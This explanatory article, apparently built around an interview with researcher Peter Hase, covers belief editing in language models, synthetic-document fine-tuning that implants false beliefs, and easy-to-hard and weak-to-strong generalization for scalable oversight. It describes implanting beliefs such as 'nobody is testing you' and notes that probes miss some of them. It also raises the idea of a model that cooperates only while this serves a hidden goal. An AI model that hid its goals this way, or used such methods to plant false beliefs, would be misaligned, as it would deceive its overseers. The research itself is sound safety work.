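- **Defining the task.** The right response to a new fact depends on background beliefs, and a fact may be compatible with many possible worlds. Developers want to be able to make any edit, including absurd ones whose consequences nobody can work out. Edits come without a source or other context. Keeping beliefs coherent also takes computation that a model could use for other goals.
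- **Building tests.** People find it hard to judge how much one fact should change the probability of another. Many claims in existing datasets are vague. Tests of error correction need to target mistakes that a particular model really makes.
- **Assuming that models have editable beliefs.** A model may be more like a simulator of many agents, or like a database, than like a single agent. Its training never taught it to revise beliefs, and it is unclear how to edit a credence.

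The problem of possible worlds arises if a reliable source reports that Barack Obama and Justin Trudeau are compatriots. They might both be American, both Canadian, or both from some third country. An edit can make the model treat the report as true, but no agreed theory determines what probability it should then assign to "Obama is American". The same problem arises with simpler edits, such as one saying that the British prime minister no longer lives at 10 Downing Street, because the prime minister might live in many other places.

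People with different background beliefs can rationally draw different conclusions from the same evidence. Suppose someone has seen every object in the world except one, and all the ravens so far were black. If the last object is a green apple, they can be certain that all ravens are black. If they still had a billion objects left to see, they would learn almost nothing about ravens from one green apple. So when an edited model draws a surprising conclusion, researchers can't call it irrational without knowing what else the model believed.

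Credences are hard to edit because a model can express uncertainty through the probability it gives an answer or in the words of the answer itself. Asked for Beyoncé's latest album, it might give "Cowboy Carter" a probability of 80%, or it might always answer "Cowboy Carter, I am 80% sure of it". If a developer wants to raise the model's confidence to 95%, raising the probability of the album's name might not change the confidence the model states. And a model that always produces the full sentence gives the name a probability of 100%, so it looks certain to anyone who reads only the probabilities. Researchers do not know which of the two reflects the model's real credence, and fine-tuning with human feedback may change which one does.

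### A comparison with an ideal reasoner

Hase and colleagues avoided some of these problems by building a small artificial world in which they could calculate the right response to an edit. They took people, places and other entities from Wikidata, a public database, and generated 204 million tokens of simple sentences about them. Some properties depended on others. For example, where a person studied made certain occupations more likely. They trained a model with 83 million weights on these sentences until it had memorized more than 90% of the 100,000 facts.

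For comparison, they fitted a *Bayesian* model, which updates its probabilities according to the rules of probability theory, to the same sentences. It starts with one imaginary observation of each possible answer and adds the observations from the text. Suppose there are ten schools, and the text places a person at school A nine times and at school B once. The probability of school A is (1 + 9) / (10 + 10) = 0.5. An edit can count as 1,000 new observations, so an edit in favor of school C raises its probability to 1,001 / 1,020, or about 0.98. If 70% of the people from school C are politicians, the probability that this person is a politician should now be at least 0.69.

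The researchers tested 5,000 edits, made with a form of fine-tuning that applies rank-one changes to the language model's MLPs. The model always gave the new answer to the edited question, and facts about other people hardly changed. But when an edit should also have changed a second fact about the same person, the model gave the right answer about that fact only 1% of the time. One edit changed the writer Grace Stone Coates's university to San Salvador University, which in this world should have changed her most likely occupation from Hollywood producer to politician. The model did not make that change, and it did not even accept the sentence stating that the new claim about her education "is true".

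The 1% figure shows how badly an edit can fail to spread, but it comes from one editing method and a tiny model. The model had not learned what words such as "not" and "and" mean even before the edits, and it may have memorized each person's occupation without connecting it to their education. Hase and his coauthors accept that a larger model might do better.

### Revising beliefs in a conversation

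Models can also take in new information through the prompt, and here there is some evidence of rational updating. Imran, Kendiukhov and colleagues (2025), in *Are LLM Belief Updates Consistent with Bayes' Theorem?*, measured how evidence in a prompt changes the relative probability of two possibilities. One test uses the sentence "My favourite author is", followed by Jane Austen or William Shakespeare, with the evidence that the speaker prefers "social observers". Bayes' theorem requires that

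log [P(*A* | *x*) / P(*B* | *x*)] − log [P(*A*) / P(*B*)] = log [P(*x* | *A*) / P(*x* | *B*)]

where *A* and *B* are the two authors and *x* is the evidence. The researchers computed each side separately from a model's token probabilities and checked how closely they agreed over 6,460 combinations.

The correlation between the two sides rose steadily with model size, from 0.48 for the smallest GPT-2 model to 0.74 for a Qwen model with about 15 billion weights. But every model changed its probabilities too little. Suppose a model initially gives the authors equal probability and treats the evidence as three times as probable from an Austen reader. It should then favor Austen by 3 to 1, but at the Qwen model's average rate of updating it would favor her by only about 1.7 to 1. Imran and colleagues do not know why, though they suspect it has to do with the evidence sentences being much less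 probable as text than the authors' names. They tested only pre-trained models, and they share the assumption that token probabilities measure credence.

*AGM-Bench* (2026) tests belief revision using logic instead of probability. It uses the AGM theory of belief revision, which Carlos Alchourrón, Peter Gärdenfors and David Makinson published in 1985. The theory is still at the core of the field, according to the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Logic of Belief Revision*. The benchmark tested seven models on 2,400 artificial scenarios in which new information might contradict what they had been told. The models usually accepted the new information and avoided contradicting themselves, but they also gave up beliefs that the new information did not affect. Over several rounds of revision, they kept claims that the scenario had withdrawn. Two reasoning models, o3-mini and DeepSeek-R1,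 did better than ordinary chat models on a single revision but got worse faster over repeated ones. Both date from early 2025, so current models may behave differently.

Edits to the weights in 2021 had similar results. They succeeded on their target but damaged other answers, and the damage grew with each edit.

### Implanting beliefs with synthetic documents

The most successful method so far for changing a model's beliefs is *synthetic document fine-tuning*, which does not involve looking for those beliefs inside the model. Researchers have a language model write thousands of news articles, textbook passages and other documents that treat a false claim as true, then train another model to predict this text. Safety researchers use this method to study how a model behaves in a situation they cannot stage, for example by making it believe that nobody is testing it.

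Slocum, Minder and colleagues (2025), in *Believe It or Not*, compared this method with persuasive prompts and with AlphaEdit, a newer method in the same family as ROME. They implanted 24 false claims in Llama 3.3 70B, one at a time, using 40,000 synthetic documents per claim mixed with an equal amount of ordinary web text. They then tested whether the model used the claim in related tasks, defended it when challenged, and represented it as true in its activations.

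One claim was that bakers usually bake cakes at 450°F, when they actually use 350°F. A model trained on the documents used 450°F when it wrote code for a smart oven. For most claims, such models also kept the belief when the researchers told them someone had just fine-tuned them on something false, and when a second model argued against it over four turns. Prompted models used the claims too, but often gave them up when challenged. AlphaEdit did poorly on nearly every test, although the researchers had to break each story into single-sentence edits to use it.

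The method was much less reliable for claims that contradict basic knowledge. A model trained to believe that gravity follows an inverse cube law used that law to solve physics problems, but correctly called it false when asked to find the errors in a text. Linear probes trained to detect implanted falsehoods caught most of them, but missed all the claims about events after the model's training data ended and three of the five about slightly earlier events. Slocum and colleagues point out that a probe may be detecting traces of the training process rather than disbelief.

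These results partly address a doubt that Hase and his coauthors raised in 2024. They saw no reason why a few steps of training on one sentence should lead a model to revise its beliefs rationally. Training on tens of thousands of varied documents can change a belief and many of its consequences. However, the documents state some of those consequences, whereas in the Bayesian test the model had to work them all out itself.

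Synthetic document training normally requires a separate training run for each set of facts. In *Can you make models believe false facts in the prompt?*, Sutradhar and Roger (2026) instead tried to train a single model, based on Qwen3-8B, to believe any fact placed inside a special tag in its prompt. They counted a success only if the model acted on the fact without mentioning that it came from the prompt. On simple questions about facts it had not seen in training, the success rate was 9% for the original model, 65% after training on 100 facts and 86% after 10,000. When a user pushed back, the beliefs were weaker than those from separate training runs.

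Sutradhar and Roger also checked for a side effect by asking models whether things such as Hogwarts were real or fictional. Models trained on documents about a single false fact became much worse at telling the difference, while the model trained with the tag kept most of its ability. Every model scored about the same on standard tests of knowledge, science and mathematics, so those tests did not detect the damage.

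## Training on easy problems and testing on hard ones

For some tasks, nobody knows the right answer, or checking it would take too long. If developers train an AI system to run a company, they can tell whether it writes polite emails, but probably not whether its ten-year strategy is sound. Supervising a model on tasks like these is the problem of *scalable oversight*, a term from a 2016 paper by Dario Amodei and colleagues.

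Hase came to the problem through research on extracting knowledge from models without *labels*, the right answers that a model normally learns from. He told Filan that it seemed odd to use no labels when the field has plenty of them, just not for the problems people most want to solve. In *The Unreasonable Effectiveness of Easy Training Data for Hard Tasks*, Hase, Bansal and colleagues (2024) therefore measured *easy-to-hard generalization*, which is how well a model does on hard problems after training only on easy ones with correct labels.

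Hase and his coauthors used questions that people had already answered, because nobody could have graded the model on unsolved problems. They pretended that the labels for the hard questions were missing. College chemistry, for example, stands in for problems that experts cannot solve.

### Supervision Gap Recovered

The study compares three accuracies, all on the same hard test questions. *Unsupervised* is the accuracy of the model with no training examples (zero-shot), *Easy* is its accuracy after training on easy questions, and *Hard* is its accuracy after training on hard ones. The *Supervision Gap Recovered* (SGR) is

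SGR = (Easy − Unsupervised) / (Hard − Unsupervised)

Suppose the three accuracies are 50%, 58% and 60%. Hard training data adds 10 points and easy data adds 8, so the SGR is 80%.

The ratio becomes unstable when hard data barely helps. If hard data raised accuracy only to 52% and easy data raised it to 51%, the SGR would be 50%. A one-point error in the accuracy after easy training would then move the SGR to 0 or 100%, while the same error in the first example would move it by only 10 points. A high SGR also doesn't mean the model is good at the task. A model that scores 20% untrained, 24% after easy training and 25% after hard training also has an SGR of 80%.

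### The results in 2024

The main model was Llama-2-70b, which Meta had released in 2023. It saw eight or ten worked examples in its prompt (in-context learning), and Hase and colleagues obtained these results on the hard questions:

| Dataset | Easy examples | Hard test questions | SGR, with 95% interval |
|---|---|---|---|
| ARC (school science) | Grades 3–5 | Grade 8 | 96% ± 10 |
| MMLU (science and math subjects) | High school | College | 97% ± 59 |
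| StrategyQA (yes-or-no trivia) | 1–2 reasoning steps | 4–5 steps | 72% ± 93 |
| GSM8k (math word problems) | 2–3 steps | 6–11 steps | 79% ± 60 |

The SGR was 98% when the ARC questions were divided by an expert's rating and 100% when they were divided by the thinking skill they require. The paper summarizes its results as an SGR of 70 to 100%. Its main text describes them as statistically significant, but the figures for MMLU and StrategyQA do not differ significantly from zero at the usual 5% level. The estimates from test questions of all difficulties range from 87 to 100%, and they are more precise because there are more of these questions.

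In the interview, Hase said that on many tasks easy data was "95% or 97%" as effective as hard data. That figure matches the results on ARC and MMLU but not on the other two datasets. He added that the gap is larger on tasks that take several steps of reasoning.

The researchers also trained linear probes and fine-tuned the model with QLoRA, which trains small add-on matrices and leaves the original weights unchanged. Each method used 160 examples. Fine-tuning kept the SGR between 70 and 100% on every dataset except GSM8k, where easy data carried over less well to hard questions. Even on GSM8k, the model could sometimes solve much longer problems than it had seen, such as one of eight steps after examples of only two or three.

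Easy data became less useful as the gap in difficulty between the training and test questions grew. On college questions, the SGR was 74% with 8th-grade examples and 57% with 3rd-grade examples. Model size made little difference, since Llama-2 models with 7, 13 and 70 billion weights all had an SGR near 100% on college questions with high school examples.

"Hard" can mean several things, so the study used seven measures:

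- school grade
- an expert's rating from 1 to 3
- the thinking skill required, from remembering to evaluating
- the length of the question
- the length of the answer
- the number of reasoning steps
- how badly smaller language models did on the question

The measures of hardness correlate only weakly. Hase attributes this to questions that are hard in one way and easy in another, such as a simple question about an obscure fact. Exam writers also mix easy and hard questions in the same test to rank students, so the expert's difficulty rating of an ARC question is a poor predictor of its grade level. Hase had hoped to find out which kind of hardness matters most for generalization, but the datasets came with different measures, so he could not separate the effect of a measure from that of its dataset.

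Easy data can even be the better choice. If a hard label costs twice as much as an easy one, the same budget buys twice as many easy examples, and probes trained on the larger easy set usually did better on hard questions. Training on easy data also gave better results on MMLU once 10% of the easy labels and 20% of the hard ones were wrong. Such error rates are plausible, since experts get at most about 72% of the questions right on GPQA, a set of graduate-level science problems.

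These conclusions depend on the models not having seen the test questions during pre-training, which Hase and colleagues could not verify. Qwen-72B, another model they tried, appeared to have trained on StrategyQA. If a model has memorized the answers to hard questions, a high SGR shows only that easy examples help it recall them.

### Why a few easy examples are enough

Filan found the result puzzling, because a person can't graduate from college with only a third-grade education. Hase explains it as *elicitation*: he thinks the model learned facts and general skills from textbooks and other text during pre-training, and that training on easy examples gets it to use the relevant ones. Ten high school biology questions don't teach the model college biology, but they may indicate that the task is to answer biology questions correctly.

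A simpler explanation would be that the examples only show the model the format of the test. The researchers checked this with trivial prompts, which use the same format but ask questions like what color a sunny sky is. The trivial prompts helped, but for three of the four combinations of model and dataset the best prompt with real questions did significantly better, so the researchers concluded that format alone is not enough to explain the effect. In the interview, Hase said that trivial prompts accounted for "somewhere around half" of the effect, though the estimate was noisy. He attributed that half to prompting the model to be truthful and the rest to telling it the subject. However, the experiment cannot separate truthfulness from format, because the trivial prompts both encourage truthful answers and show the format.

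Filan pointed out that elicitation complicates the search for beliefs, because a model may know things that its answers don't show until it gets a few related examples. On MMLU questions of all difficulties, Llama-2-70b got 48% right with no examples in the prompt and 57% with ten, using the same weights. A credence calculated from its answers would therefore depend on what came earlier in the prompt. Hase agreed that elicitation and measuring beliefs are connected, since examples in a prompt help produce the understanding and honesty that we have to assume when we measure a belief.

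### Two ways to read the result

Filan saw two possible conclusions if elicitation is the right explanation, and he applied them to CEO-bot, his name for a system that runs a company. The experiments might be unrepresentative, because people will want CEO-bot to do things that no model has learned to do. Or they might be good news, because models know much more than they appear to and need only a little help to show it.

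Hase replied that the results are promising if developers have good reason to think a system is already competent and only want to steer it. They are much weaker evidence about how a model would handle a task that is new to it as well as to people. That case is closer to older research on *compositional generalization*, in which a network must combine familiar skills in a way its training data never showed. Neural networks often failed such tests, and Hase suspects that his models did better because pre-training had already given them many of the skills they needed.

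Some new problems no longer need a human label. In 2026, AI systems solved several open problems in mathematics and computer science with proofs that a program can check step by step. Developers can grade such an answer even if no person could have found it, but no such program exists for judging CEO-bot's strategy.

### Learning from a teacher who makes mistakes

At about the same time, OpenAI published a similar study, *Weak-to-Strong Generalization* (Burns, Izmailov and colleagues, 2023), which used a small model in place of the human supervisor. The small model labeled all the training data, with many mistakes, and a much larger model then trained on these labels.

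Hase connected easy-to-hard and weak-to-strong training by describing a labeler who gives a probability to each of a question's four possible answers. These might be 1, 0, 0 and 0 on an easy question, and 0.25 each on a very hard one. Their entropy, −Σ *p* log₂ *p*, measures how unsure the labeler is. It is 0 bits for the easy question, 2 bits for the very hard one, and about 1.36 bits for a question in between with probabilities of 0.7, 0.1, 0.1 and 0.1. Easy-to-hard training keeps only the questions with low entropy, so nearly all the labels are correct but hard questions are missing. Weak-to-strong training keeps every question and uses the labeler's best guess as the label. If the labeler's probabilities are accurate, that guess will be wrong 30% of the time for questions like the one in between.

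The two studies also use different baselines. OpenAI's measure, the *performance gap recovered* (PGR), starts from the weak teacher's accuracy rather than the untrained strong model's. In the example with accuracies of 50%, 58% and 60%, a teacher with 40% accuracy would give a PGR of (58 − 40) / (60 − 40), or 90%, while one with 56% accuracy would give 50%. The teacher is the natural baseline for someone deciding whether to do a task themselves or delegate it. Hase preferred the untrained model because it sometimes does better than a layperson. *Unsupervised Elicitation of Language Models* (2025) includes one such task, on which human labelers were only 60% accurate and pre-trained models did far better.

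Strong models usually outperformed their teachers, but the size of the gain varied widely. On standard language tasks, the largest student with the smallest teacher had a median PGR of about 25%. The median rose to nearly 80% when Burns and colleagues added a term to the training objective that rewards the student for keeping its own confident predictions. On chess puzzles, the PGR was close to zero with the smallest teachers and could exceed 40% when teacher and student were closer in size.

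Hase's main criticism concerned *early stopping*, or ending training before the model has fully fitted the data. A student that trains for too long on flawed labels starts to copy the flaws. On the language tasks, stopping at the best moment raised the PGR by 15 points over training to the end, but finding that moment required the true labels, which Burns and colleagues say makes it invalid as a method. Hase said his own team didn't have this problem. With clean, easy data, more training generally improved performance on hard questions, although his team's paper contains little analysis of this.

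Hase also recalled that OpenAI's easy-to-hard tests, in an appendix, had gone well. They did on many of the language tasks. In chess, models trained on easy puzzles improved on somewhat harder ones. But on the hardest puzzles, they did no better than with no training, or slightly worse.

Weak-to-strong training has since been used to test automated research. In *Automated Weak-to-Strong Researcher*, Wen, Qiu and colleagues gave the problem to nine AI agents running on Claude Opus 4.6. Two of the researchers had spent seven days tuning earlier methods on a dataset of chat preferences and reached a PGR of 0.23. The agents reached 0.97 in five days. Their best method also worked on math and coding datasets. But when the researchers tried another of the top methods on Claude Sonnet 4 with Anthropic's production system, the gain was too small to distinguish from noise. The agents could also submit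 unlimited attempts to a program that scored them against the true labels, which nobody would have for a task that people cannot check.

### Tests on newer models

The most direct challenge to Hase's result comes from Kordi, Nayak and colleagues (2025), in *Revisiting Generalization Across Difficulty Levels*. They measured difficulty by how thousands of language models had done on each question, using a formula from educational testing:

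P(correct) = 1 / (1 + exp(−(θ − β)))

Here θ is the model's ability and β is the question's difficulty. A model with an ability of 1 has a 73% chance of correctly answering a question of difficulty 0 and a 12% chance for one of difficulty 3. The researchers sorted each of six datasets into ten difficulty levels, fine-tuned models from the Qwen 2.5 and Llama 3 families on one level at a time, and tested them on the other nine.

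Training mostly helped on questions close in difficulty to the training questions. On MMLU-Pro, a harder version of MMLU, models trained on the easiest tenth of questions did well at nearby difficulty levels, but their accuracy dropped quickly in the harder half. When the gap in difficulty was large enough, accuracy fell below the zero-shot level. Training on the hardest questions often didn't help with easy ones or made the models worse at them.

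Kordi and colleagues think earlier work overestimated generalization because it used human measures of difficulty and only two or three difficulty levels. Human measures did prove to be poor predictors of how hard a problem is for models. The number of reasoning steps, for instance, had a correlation of 0.49 with difficulty for models on GSM8k and −0.08 on MATH, a set of competition problems. But human measures are the relevant ones for scalable oversight, because people have to write the labels. The 2024 study also included a model-based measure, and the SGR stayed high on that measure too.

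Differences in training may explain more. Hase's main results came from examples in a prompt, which leave the weights unchanged, and his fine-tuning usually made about 12 updates to the add-on matrices. Kordi and colleagues changed every weight over five passes through the data, which gives a model more opportunity to lose existing skills. Their models had also already learned to follow instructions, so there may have been less left to elicit. On ARC, almost none of the training levels made a difference, so there was almost no gap for easy data to recover. None of this explains the MMLU-Pro results, where only training on nearby levels helped.

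Other recent tests suggest that the training method matters. In *Can Large Language Models Generalize Procedures Across Representations?* (2026), training on easy problems improved performance on hard ones with every method except plain supervised fine-tuning, the method Kordi and colleagues used. Reinforcement learning did best. But hard data still worked better in another study of reinforcement learning, *Rethinking RL Evaluation* (2025). A model trained on the easiest of five levels scored 97.5% on that level and 32.5% on the hardest, while models trained on the top two levels did better at every level. The second result is more informative, since any model would find the hardest level more difficult.

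*Every Coin Has Two Sides* (2026) tested *on-policy distillation*, in which a student model writes its own answers and learns from a teacher model's feedback on them. Training on grade-school problems and training on very hard ones led to average scores less than two points apart, though a mix of difficulties generally did better than either. Easy data can still be surprisingly effective, but developers can't count on an SGR near 100% when the gap in difficulty is large or the method is different.

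### Skills and values

Filan's deeper worry was that a model's skills might generalize even if good values do not. A model might learn to cooperate with people only while doing so serves a hidden goal. On easy examples it would behave just like a model that shares its developers' values, so the developers could not tell from its success on them which kind of model they had trained.

Hase thought the contrast was fair. Knowing biology helps a model predict text, but it is less clear that pre-training or RLHF leads a model to adopt human values. He wanted to see the same kind of experiment on values, in which developers train a model on cases where harm is easy to judge and then take the time to judge its behavior in harder ones.

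The closest evidence in OpenAI's study is discouraging. It comes from *reward models*, which developers use in RLHF to predict which of two responses people will prefer. The PGR on this task was usually about 10%, much lower than on the language tasks. Training the student on the conversations without the ratings, and then stopping at the best moment, raised it to between 30 and 40%. These students learned from a weak teacher's labels, including its mistakes, rather than from correct labels on easy problems, so the result is only indirect evidence about Hase's method. A model could also be good at predicting what people prefer without caring about what they want.

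*Three Concrete Challenges and Two Hopes for the Safety of Unsupervised Elicitation* (Canavan, Shrivastava and colleagues, 2026) tested a related problem, in which something other than the truth stands out to the model. They trained a linear probe on simple statements about which of two numbers is larger, then used it to pick the correct solution to a math problem. The probe did worse when the prompt said that a character agreed with a randomly chosen solution. When the task was to judge the accuracy of political statements, most of the methods they tried sorted the statements by political leaning instead. Combining easy labeled examples with methods that need no labels helped in some cases, but not reliably.
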